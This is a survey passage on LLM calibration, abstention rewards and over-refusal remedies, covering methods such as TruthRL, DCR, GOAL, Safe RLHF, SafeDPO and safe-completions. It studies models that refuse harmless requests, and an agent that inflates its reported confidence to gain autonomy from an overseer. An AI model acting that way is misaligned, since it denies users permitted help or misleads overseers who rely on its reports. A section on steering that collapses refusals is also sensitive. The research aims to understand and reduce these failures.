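Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins and that a model can lower it without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The model in the table is correct 71% of the time. If it reported 71% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero, but a user could not tell from the confidence scores which answers were wrong.

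Two other measures reveal this problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Constant confidence of 71% gives a Brier score of 0.21, while a model with 100% confidence in every correct answer and 0% in every wrong one would score 0. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

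Developers rarely publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public documents for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose we ask a model which gas bleach and vinegar give off. We could measure its confidence in three ways:

- **Token probability** is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In free text, the probability is divided among wordings such as "Chlorine" and "It's chlorine gas".
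- **Stated confidence** is what the model writes when we ask how sure it is, such as "90%" or "fairly sure".
- **Agreement across samples** is the share of repeated answers with the same meaning. If 14 of 20 samples name chlorine, the confidence is 70%, however the model words them.

A model's calibration can depend on how its confidence is measured. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six base models and their finished versions possible answers to multiple-choice questions and asked whether each was correct. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, the probability of the token "true" had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02, but the confidence it wrote as a percentage had an ECE of 0.46. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that stated confidence can also vary between samples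 that give the same answer. Most users see only the text, so well-calibrated token probabilities help them only if the wording reflects those probabilities.

### How training changes confidence

Pretraining encourages calibration because its loss penalises a probability that is too high or too low. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to one answer on each of a set of two-option questions, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, so further training should make this correction.

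*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to agreement across samples. To make a correction in free text, the model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. This should be easy for a short factual answer and hard when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. In tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any of these formats.

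Preference training has no such correction. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one of two answers on each question in a set, and the majority's choice is correct on 70% of the questions. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, majority amplification makes the optimal model give the majority's answer 99.98% of the time. That answer is still right on only 70% of the questions, so the model's ECE is about 0.30. At β = 1, the model would favour the same answer but give it 70% of the time, and so would be well calibrated. Slocum and colleagues expect the RLHF optimum to be badly calibrated for this reason, which is why Soft Preference Learning gives randomness its own weight.

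DPO's loss, which depends only on the gap between two answers, has a similar effect. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that ranking the pairs accurately pushes the model towards overconfidence in the preferred answers.

Both effects concern token probabilities and agreement across samples. Stated confidence can also rise because training rewards models for sounding sure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and others, who found that the reward models used with PPO often favour confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct.

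### What post-training does in practice

In an early public example, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the figure.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in six more recent open models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the four answer letters:

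| Model | Base, accuracy | Base, ECE | Finished chat model, accuracy | Finished chat model, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.07 | 69.1% | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.06 | 79.3% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.04 | 73.0% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.04 | 83.2% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.06 | 58.1% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.10 | 74.5% | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. Most of the change came from the trained weights. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 when the finished models received the questions as plain text, and to 0.22 in the usual chat format. Stated confidence was also worse calibrated in all six finished models than in their base versions.

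Part of the problem in chat is that models give an answer higher confidence when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's or the user's turn and asked models how likely it was to be correct. The models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. Moving it to the user's turn lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of these estimates by 0.18, with no further training.

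These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of preference training. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning caused most of the harm to calibration and that RLHF added little. *The Alignment Paradox*, a 2026 comparison of Tülu 3's checkpoints, found a larger effect from preference training, with confident errors rising from 258 after SFT to 621 after DPO. Both findings can be right because a count of confident errors rises whenever a model becomes surer of everything, while ECE also takes correct answers into account.

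Some of the damage may be easy to repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that an RLHF model looked badly calibrated but that a sampling temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. With two options, this temperature turns a probability of 99% into 86%. The repair works when training has sharpened all the probabilities in roughly the same way, but according to the paper, more intensive training might cause distortions that a single temperature can't undo.

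Repeated sampling can also miss uncertainty that depends on the wording of a question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than its base model. A chat model might therefore give the same answer in every sample, but consistently give a different one when the user rephrases the question.

### When the trained model looks better calibrated

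Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, reports the opposite result. On 500 GSM8K school mathematics problems, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B had an ECE of 0.65, compared with 0.28 for the instruction-tuned version.

A gain in accuracy could explain this even if the model became no better at judging its own answers. A model that always reported 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.65 if it were right 25% of the time and 0.28 if it were right 62% of the time. Cataneo does not give the two accuracies, but instruction tuning often makes small models much more accurate on worked problems. On MMLU, accuracy rose by less than 5 points on average, too little to offset the increase in confidence.

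The task also matters, because school mathematics usually needs several steps of reasoning, and Nakkiran and colleagues' theory does not predict that base models will be calibrated on such problems. In Cataneo's test, the base model's token probabilities had almost no correlation with correctness (0.035), so there was little calibration for training to damage.

Cataneo also doesn't specify which kind of confidence the two ECE values measure, and the result comes from one small model. The result is a good reason not to claim that post-training always raises ECE, but it is weak evidence against the pattern on factual questions. The trained model was still overconfident in another part of the experiment. When Cataneo supplied an outside confidence estimate of 25% and then asked the model in ordinary language how confident it was, it answered 65% on average.

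### Why guessing pays

A well-calibrated model can still give false answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model work out a date mentioned only once in its training data. In an idealised setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate on facts without such a pattern must be at least roughly the share that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

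Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails because developers optimise for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer with invented facts.

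A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Let p be the chance that an answer is right. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs c points and abstaining earns 0. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)c.

This is positive when p(1 + c) > c, so the model should answer only if

p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 0, the threshold is 0, so the model should always guess. With c = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

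| Chance of being right | Expected score at c = 0 | Expected score at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question. For a threshold t, the matching penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), which is 3 for t = 0.75, although their text prints 2. A model that can follow any stated threshold could serve both a trivia player who welcomes guesses and a doctor who does not.

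The rule also shows why calibration matters for abstention. At c = 3, a model that is 90% confident will answer, but if it is right only 60% of the time at that confidence, its expected score is −0.6 and it should have abstained. A better scoring rule therefore gives the model a reason to abstain, but the model also needs accurate confidence estimates to do so at the right times.

Kalai and colleagues' argument is about incentives, and they do not test it by training models under different scoring rules. A benchmark affects a model only if the model's developers train or select for a high score on it. The claim that current benchmarks keep hallucinations common is plausible, but their analysis does not measure how much of the problem benchmarks cause.

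### Rewarding abstention in training

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the incentive in *TruthRL* by training models on factual questions with GRPO and a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This corresponds to c = 1, so the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

If a GRPO group contains one abstention and three wrong answers, the average reward is −0.75, so the abstention scores above average and training makes it more likely. If the other three answers are correct, the average is +0.75 and training makes the abstention less likely. Under a two-way reward that gives −1 for both errors and abstentions, an abstention never scores higher than a wrong answer.

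The main result is for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. Wrong answers, which Wei and colleagues call hallucinations, fell from 43.5% to 19.4% after training. Accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and abstention rose from 7.7% to 24.0%. Of the questions it attempted, the model answered 53% correctly before training and 74% afterwards.

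They also varied the reward for abstaining. If this reward is a, the rule becomes p > (1 + a)/2, which gives the thresholds in the second column.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same as an error) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

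The results follow the order that the rule predicts. Raising the reward from −1 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 20 points and accuracy by 4 points. Raising it further to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 4 more points and accuracy by another 6.

Accuracy fell in some settings. Without retrieved documents, the Llama model's accuracy on CRAG fell from 40.1% to 38.7%, while wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3% and abstention tripled to 45.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B without documents, average accuracy over four question sets fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. The training turned many errors into abstentions, but only the Llama model with documents also gave more correct answers on average.

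Training a model to abstain can make it abstain too often. R-Tuning uses SFT to teach "I don't know" for questions the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, which was outside the training data, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of problems. TruthRL abstained on 2.7%, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% before training to 84.6%. It still abstained on 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly.

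TruthRL needs reference answers to calculate its reward, so it cannot replace preferences on open-ended questions. It also trains the model to use a single confidence threshold for answering. A deployment where errors do more harm would need a different reward or a model that can follow a threshold stated in the prompt.

### Helpfulness, autonomy and calibration

A model acting as an agent may have to report its confidence to an overseer before it acts. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such model can always choose the most useful action while also always acting without asking a human and always reporting its true chance of success.

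Suppose a system lets an agent act alone if it reports at least a 70% chance of success. On one task, the most useful action has a 50% chance. If the agent reports 50%, it has to ask for approval and loses autonomy. If it reports 70%, it is no longer calibrated. It could instead choose an easier action with an 80% chance of success, but then it is less helpful. The agent can have any two of autonomy, calibration and helpfulness, provided that some action is likely enough to succeed.

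The impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions. If the most useful action on some tasks falls below the required confidence, an honest agent that chooses it cannot receive automatic approval on every task. An overseer who set the threshold sensibly would not want those actions approved automatically. The theorem does not apply if the most useful action on every task meets the threshold, or if approval does not depend on reported confidence.

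The theorem also requires the reported confidence to be correct for each task, which is stricter than having a low ECE. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 60% chance on the rest. If it always reports 75%, its ECE is zero and it always passes the 70% threshold. All three properties then hold under the weaker definition, but the overseer can't use the reports to identify the riskier tasks.

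The analysis of incentives is more informative. Lovén and colleagues give the agent a penalty of w_C(r − p)² for reporting r when its true chance is p, and a reward of w_A R for an approved action, where R is the value of the task and the two w terms are weights. The agent gains by inflating its report to the threshold τ when

w_A R > w_C(τ − p)².

In the example, τ − p is 0.2, so exaggeration gives a net gain if w_A R is more than 0.04 w_C. Even a small reward for autonomy can outweigh the calibration penalty when the true chance is close to the threshold.

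An overseer who knows these incentives can compensate. If w_A R is 0.04 w_C for every task, the agent will exaggerate by at most 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.9 then allows exactly the actions with at least a 70% chance of success, so the decisions are right even though the reports are still inflated. This requires the agent to know its own chance of success, which the calibration results above make doubtful for current models.

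Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by using this payoff to select the best of up to 32 answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, adding a strong reward for clearing the threshold raised the Brier score of the selected answers by 41%. The other two models showed the same pattern. The selection used the payoff formula and the known correct answers, so the experiment confirms how the formula behaves but does not show what training would do. The researchers measured confidence by token probability because, in an earlier trial, the model had stated 100% confidence in 93% of its selected answers.

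Ordinary RLHF and DPO fall outside the trilemma because they do not reward calibration. Lovén and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of models trained with these methods to rewards that favour confident-sounding answers, and better rewards could reduce it. The trilemma applies once a developer rewards both accurate confidence and independent action. One solution Lovén and colleagues propose is to have confidence reported by a separate model that is not rewarded for getting actions approved. Another is to enforce honest reports and pass uncertain tasks to a more capable person or system. Both solutions give up some autonomy to keep the reports accurate.

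## Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

Training a model to refuse harmful requests tends to make it refuse harmless ones too, because the two can share wording. Researchers have reduced this over-refusal by teaching models to tell such requests apart. Other methods change what training rewards, either by limiting the expected harm of answers or by scoring each answer's safety instead of classifying requests as acceptable or forbidden.

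### How a model learns the wrong cue

A model may refuse to tell a programmer how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program. This can happen if words like "kill" appear in its training pairs only in harmful prompts, where refusal is the preferred response. Such data cannot show whether the word or the intention justified the refusal.

In an invented example, a model's log-odds of refusing start at −3 and rise by w₁ if the prompt contains an alarming word and by w₂ if the user wants to hurt someone. A harmful training prompt has both features, so training on it raises both weights equally.

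| Prompt | Before training | w₁ = 2, w₂ = 2 | w₁ = 4, w₂ = 4 | w₁ = 0, w₂ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill my neighbour? | 5% | 73% | 99% | 99% |
| How do I kill a Python process? | 5% | 27% | 73% | 5% |
| How do I stop a Python process? | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The last two columns fit the harmful prompt equally well, but only the last avoids over-refusal. To favour the last column, the preference data must include harmless prompts that contain alarming words, with answers preferred to refusals.

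A real network has no such labelled weights, but refusals spread in a similar way. Training that makes refusal more likely for one prompt also makes it more likely for others, roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They trained three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They used SFT rather than preference training, but preference training on pairs where the refusal is preferred also raises the refusal's probability, except when likelihood displacement reverses the effect.

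The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless lookalikes rose above 20%. The smallest model's probability of refusing even a question about hurricanes reached about 10% partway through training. The gradients of harmful prompts and lookalikes were similar throughout training, which means ordinary safety training did not teach the models to separate them.

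### Separating the prompts first

Lu and colleagues' remedy, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), adds a stage before ordinary safety training. It uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resemble them, all without answers. A contrastive loss pulls together the model's internal representations of prompts of the same kind and pushes apart those of different kinds, more strongly when a pair is hard to distinguish. The loss acts on a middle layer while the later layers stay frozen.

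The lookalikes came from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, so DCR's scores of 93 to 98% on that test do not show how well it generalises. The table therefore gives the compliance rate (the share of harmless prompts the model answers) averaged over four other tests.

| | Compliance, safety training only | Compliance, with DCR | Safe responses to harmful prompts, safety training only | Safe responses, with DCR |
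|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% | 88% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 88% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 92% | 93% | 91% |

Adding the lookalikes to the safety training data instead, with helpful answers, raised average compliance by about 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B but did not raise it for the other two models. The benefit of DCR therefore came from both the prompts and how it used them.

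DCR had some drawbacks. A judge model rated the two larger models' answers better than those of the ordinary safety-trained models only 46% of the time, and Llama's score on one science test fell from 56% to 51%. Another method that edits the model's activations matched DCR's average compliance on Qwen2.5-7B, but the judge rated its answers better only 36% of the time.

### Why correct examples may not be enough

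Models can still refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, even when the training data includes helpful answers to these lookalikes. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer two reasons in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. First, in plots of Llama 2's internal representations, harmful prompts and lookalikes are visibly separate at layer 13 but overlap more in deeper layers. Second, refusals are repetitive, so the gradients from harmful examples point in similar directions and add up. Helpful answers vary more, and their gradients are more scattered.

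Some harmless requests look like harmful ones. The gradients from harmful training examples are more similar to the gradient for refusing such a request than to the gradient for helping with it. Each update on harmful examples can therefore make refusal more likely relative to a helpful answer, even though no example trains the model to refuse these harmless requests.

Their method, GOAL, finds the ten main directions among the harmful examples' gradients. It then removes any part of a lookalike's gradient g that lies along those directions:

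g_new = g − Pg,

where P projects a vector onto the ten directions. If there were only one such direction, (1, 0), a gradient of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The model can still learn the helpful answer from what remains. A contrastive loss, similar to DCR's, also separates the representations of the two kinds of prompt.

GOAL leaves the gradients from harmful examples unchanged, so they still push the model towards refusal, the effect that motivated the method. Chen and colleagues accept this because weakening those gradients could make the model less safe.

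Three chat models that had already had safety training were trained further on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary prompts and 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Compliance is the average score on five over-refusal tests, and safety is measured with a collection of four tests.

| | Compliance: original | SFT | GOAL | Safety: original | SFT | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 72% | 76% | 86% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
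| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 85% | 91% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60% | 84% | 90% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

For the Llama models, about four-fifths of the improvement came from plain SFT on the new examples. GOAL itself added 5 to 10 points over SFT. On Llama 2 7B, combining the projection and the contrastive loss worked better than using either alone, which reached 87% and 86% respectively.

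DCR did much less well in this comparison, scoring within 3 points of plain SFT on every model. This may be because DCR is meant to come before safety training, and these models had already learned to refuse. Correct examples alone also helped much more here than in the DCR experiments, where they made little difference. Chat models that already refuse too often may gain more from such examples than base models learning to refuse for the first time.

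### When reducing hallucination weakens refusal

Making a model more truthful can also make it refuse fewer harmful requests. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested two existing methods for improving truthfulness on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Inference-Time Intervention strengthens attention heads linked to true answers (attention heads carry information between tokens). TruthX shifts the model's internal state in a direction learned from truthful and untruthful answers. Both methods improved factual accuracy on TruthfulQA but also made the model answer more harmful requests.

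In a third experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a very small addition to the model's weights on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which gave them a single "hallucination direction". They then steered the model in the opposite direction at varying strengths.

| Steering away from hallucination | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Unsafe answers on AdvBench | Unsafe answers on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
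| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Strength 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Strength 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Strength 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| Strength 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The first two steps changed little. The large gains in accuracy came with a collapse in refusals. Strong steering can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to truthfulness, so steering in a random direction at the same strength would be a useful control.

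To find the cause, they switched off one attention head at a time and measured

C = fall in log-probability of the wrong answer − fall in log-probability of the right answer.

If switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, the difference, C, is 0.4, and the head supports the wrong answer. The same test with harmful answers and refusals identified the heads that support refusal. Some heads supported both wrong answers and refusal, and steering towards truthfulness weakened them. Disrupting the 20 heads with the most overlap made the original model answer many more harmful requests. This is good evidence that those heads contribute to refusal, but it does not show that they account for the whole effect of steering.

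The proposed fix uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into features that are easier to separate. It identifies features linked to refusal but not to hallucination, then removes their directions from every fine-tuning update so that fine-tuning doesn't disturb refusals. GOAL uses the same kind of projection for the opposite purpose, removing refusal directions from the updates for harmless lookalikes.

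When the model was fine-tuned on harmless common-sense questions, the fix lowered unsafe answers on AdvBench to 0.6%, from 2.9% with standard fine-tuning using small added weights (LoRA). Average accuracy on seven tasks also fell, from 76.4% to 75.1%. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, the fix lowered unsafe answers from 55.2% to 4.0%. The model fine-tuned with the fix scored 36.5% on TruthfulQA's single-answer test, up from 34.8% before fine-tuning.

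This shows that fine-tuning need not weaken refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues applied the fix to a different kind of training, so it may not work with the strong truthfulness steering in the table. The safety tests contained only harmful requests, so over-refusal could have increased without affecting the scores.

### Helpfulness with a limit on harm

When raters give a single preference, they have to decide for themselves how much harm a more helpful answer can justify. A developer can instead collect two judgements and train a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. Training then solves

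maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E[c(y)] ≤ d,

where d is the highest average cost that the developer will accept. The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty, which gives the Lagrangian:

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − λ(E[c(y)] − d).

The weight λ is never negative. Training alternates between improving the model and adjusting λ. If the average cost is above d, λ rises. If the cost is below d, λ falls, so training can put more emphasis on helpfulness. For any fixed λ, the optimum is the usual one with r − λc in place of r.

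Suppose instructions for a harmful request have a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. For a harmless request that looks similar, a useful answer also has a reward of 2 and a refusal has a reward of 1, but the cost model wrongly assigns the useful answer a cost of 0.3. The table shows the optimal model at β = 0.1 if the reference model answers and refuses equally often.

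| λ | Gives the harmful instructions | Answers the harmless lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1.46 | 1% | 99.6% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 0.7% |

A 1% limit on the harmful instructions gives a weight of λ = 1.46 and barely affects the harmless question. At a higher weight, a small error in the cost model causes near-total over-refusal.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach to language models. Raters ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The cost model was trained on these labels to score unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. Raters agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

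After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful. The later rounds added prompts that had got past the previous model's safeguards, so the limit on harmfulness scores was not the only reason for the improvement.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. For an ideal model, a fixed weight equal to the final λ would give the same optimum. A limit is more practical because training finds the weight and can change it as the model improves.

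Under a limit on average cost, very safe answers can offset dangerous ones. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

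### SafeDPO

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the stricter requirement that the model never give an unsafe answer. It sets the reward of every unsafe answer to minus infinity, so the optimal model gives those answers zero probability and keeps safe answers in the same proportions as ordinary preference training would. This solution exists as long as the reference model can give at least one safe answer to every prompt, which it usually can by refusing.

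This leads to a simple rule for preparing the preference pairs, using only a safe or unsafe label for each answer:

| Preferred answer | Other answer | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Kept |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swapped, so that the safe answer is preferred |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discarded |

Ordinary DPO on these pairs needs no reward model, cost model or λ. SafeDPO also adds a margin Δ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. The loss for these pairs becomes −log σ(G − Δ), where G is the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. Once G reaches 5, ordinary DPO has almost stopped pushing the two answers apart, but SafeDPO with a margin of 10 still pushes at 99% of full strength.

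Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change the optimum, because the gap must already be infinite for a safe answer to always win. *BSO* (2026) objects that the margin is a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. Both points are correct, because a margin can leave the optimum unchanged without following from the objective. The margin can still affect a real training run, and a value of 50 made the model less helpful. The loss still depends on a gap, so it does not rule out likelihood displacement.

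In the main experiment, based on Alpaca-7B and about 27,000 pairs, a cost model rated about 97% of SafeDPO's answers as harmless. Five people also rated answers to 100 test questions:

| | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| SafeDPO | 0.94 | 0.50 |

SafeDPO matched Safe RLHF with much simpler training, but people rated both models far less helpful than the SFT model. GPT-4 instead gave SafeDPO the highest helpfulness score. Kim and colleagues suspect that judges like GPT-4 partly reward safety when asked to rate helpfulness.

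The comparison also used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones that gives direct evidence of over-refusal after preference training. SACPO, one of the methods compared, trains first for helpfulness and then for safety.

| | Refused harmless prompts | Harmless answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness, without pairs that prefer an unsafe answer | 0.4% | 26.5% |
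| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO gave no harmful answers but refused 31 harmless prompts, while Safe RLHF refused only 8 harmless prompts but answered 31 of the harmful ones unsafely. Which is better depends on how much harm the unsafe answers could cause. The second row also shows that deleting bad examples reduces unsafe answers much less than training against such answers does.

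Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict limit, but the limit does not require them. An answer about killing a character in a video game is safe, so the ideal model would still give it. The over-refusal must come from how the trained model generalises to prompts that resemble harmful ones, which is the problem that DCR and GOAL address. Neither study tested its method with SafeDPO.

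### Fixed weights, limits and gradient balancing

A third way to combine goals is to choose the weights from the gradients at each training step. Suppose that four goals related to helpfulness would move the model in the direction (1, 0), and safety would move it in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). With equal weights, the average step is (0.68, 0.16), which makes safety worse because its inner product with the safety direction is −0.28. Giving safety half the total weight produces (0.2, 0.4), which has an inner product of 0.2 with both directions, so the step improves every goal.

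The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds such weights by looking for the shortest weighted average of the gradients. It tends to give too much weight to a goal with a small gradient, even if the model has nearly achieved it. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, correct for this by dividing each gradient by its loss L_i before choosing the weights:

choose weights c_i to minimise ‖Σ c_i ∇L_i / L_i‖, with Σ c_i = 1 and no negative weights.

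They then apply the weights to the original gradients. This favours goals that still seem far from their optimum, but each step is guaranteed to improve every goal only when the losses are equal. DPO losses all start at log 2, so the difference may be small early in training.

Two small models were trained on UltraFeedback, with a separate DPO loss for each of instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared their answers with the best ones in the dataset, and the score was their percentage of wins minus their percentage of losses.

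| Gemma 2 2B | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| Equal fixed weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |

Gradient balancing beat equal weights by less than one point on every goal. Vári-Kakas and colleagues used four goals that often align, and harmlessness was not among them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the conflict between helpfulness and refusal, where they expect the method to help more.

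The three approaches also require different decisions from the developer. With a fixed weight, the developer decides how much helpfulness one unit of harm is worth, which is hard to know in advance. With a limit, the developer decides how much harm is acceptable. This is closer to how people usually think about safety, but the method depends on an accurate cost model. Gradient balancing requires neither number. It makes changes that improve every goal, but once no such changes remain, it provides no way to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for more help.

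### Judging the answer instead of the request

All of these methods can still produce a model that either answers in full or refuses outright. Both options work poorly for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance. The model answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one with more suspicious wording.

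OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, is safe-completion training. SFT first teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a safer way to reach the user's goal. These invented scores show how the reward might apply to a question about toxic gases from cleaning products:

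| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for producing the gas | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Which products not to mix, and what to do after exposure | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| The same, with some risky detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A safety score of zero makes the product zero however helpful the answer is, and a bare refusal scores low. But the product does not set a strict limit on how much safety can be traded for helpfulness. In the last row, a slightly less safe answer scores higher because it is more helpful.

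Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones, except for a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Among safe answers, its helpfulness was slightly higher on harmless and dual-use prompts, and more than one point higher on a four-point scale on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and safety advice a higher one.

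People then compared answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. Each helpfulness figure is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which they judged that model's answer more helpful.

| | Safe answers | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
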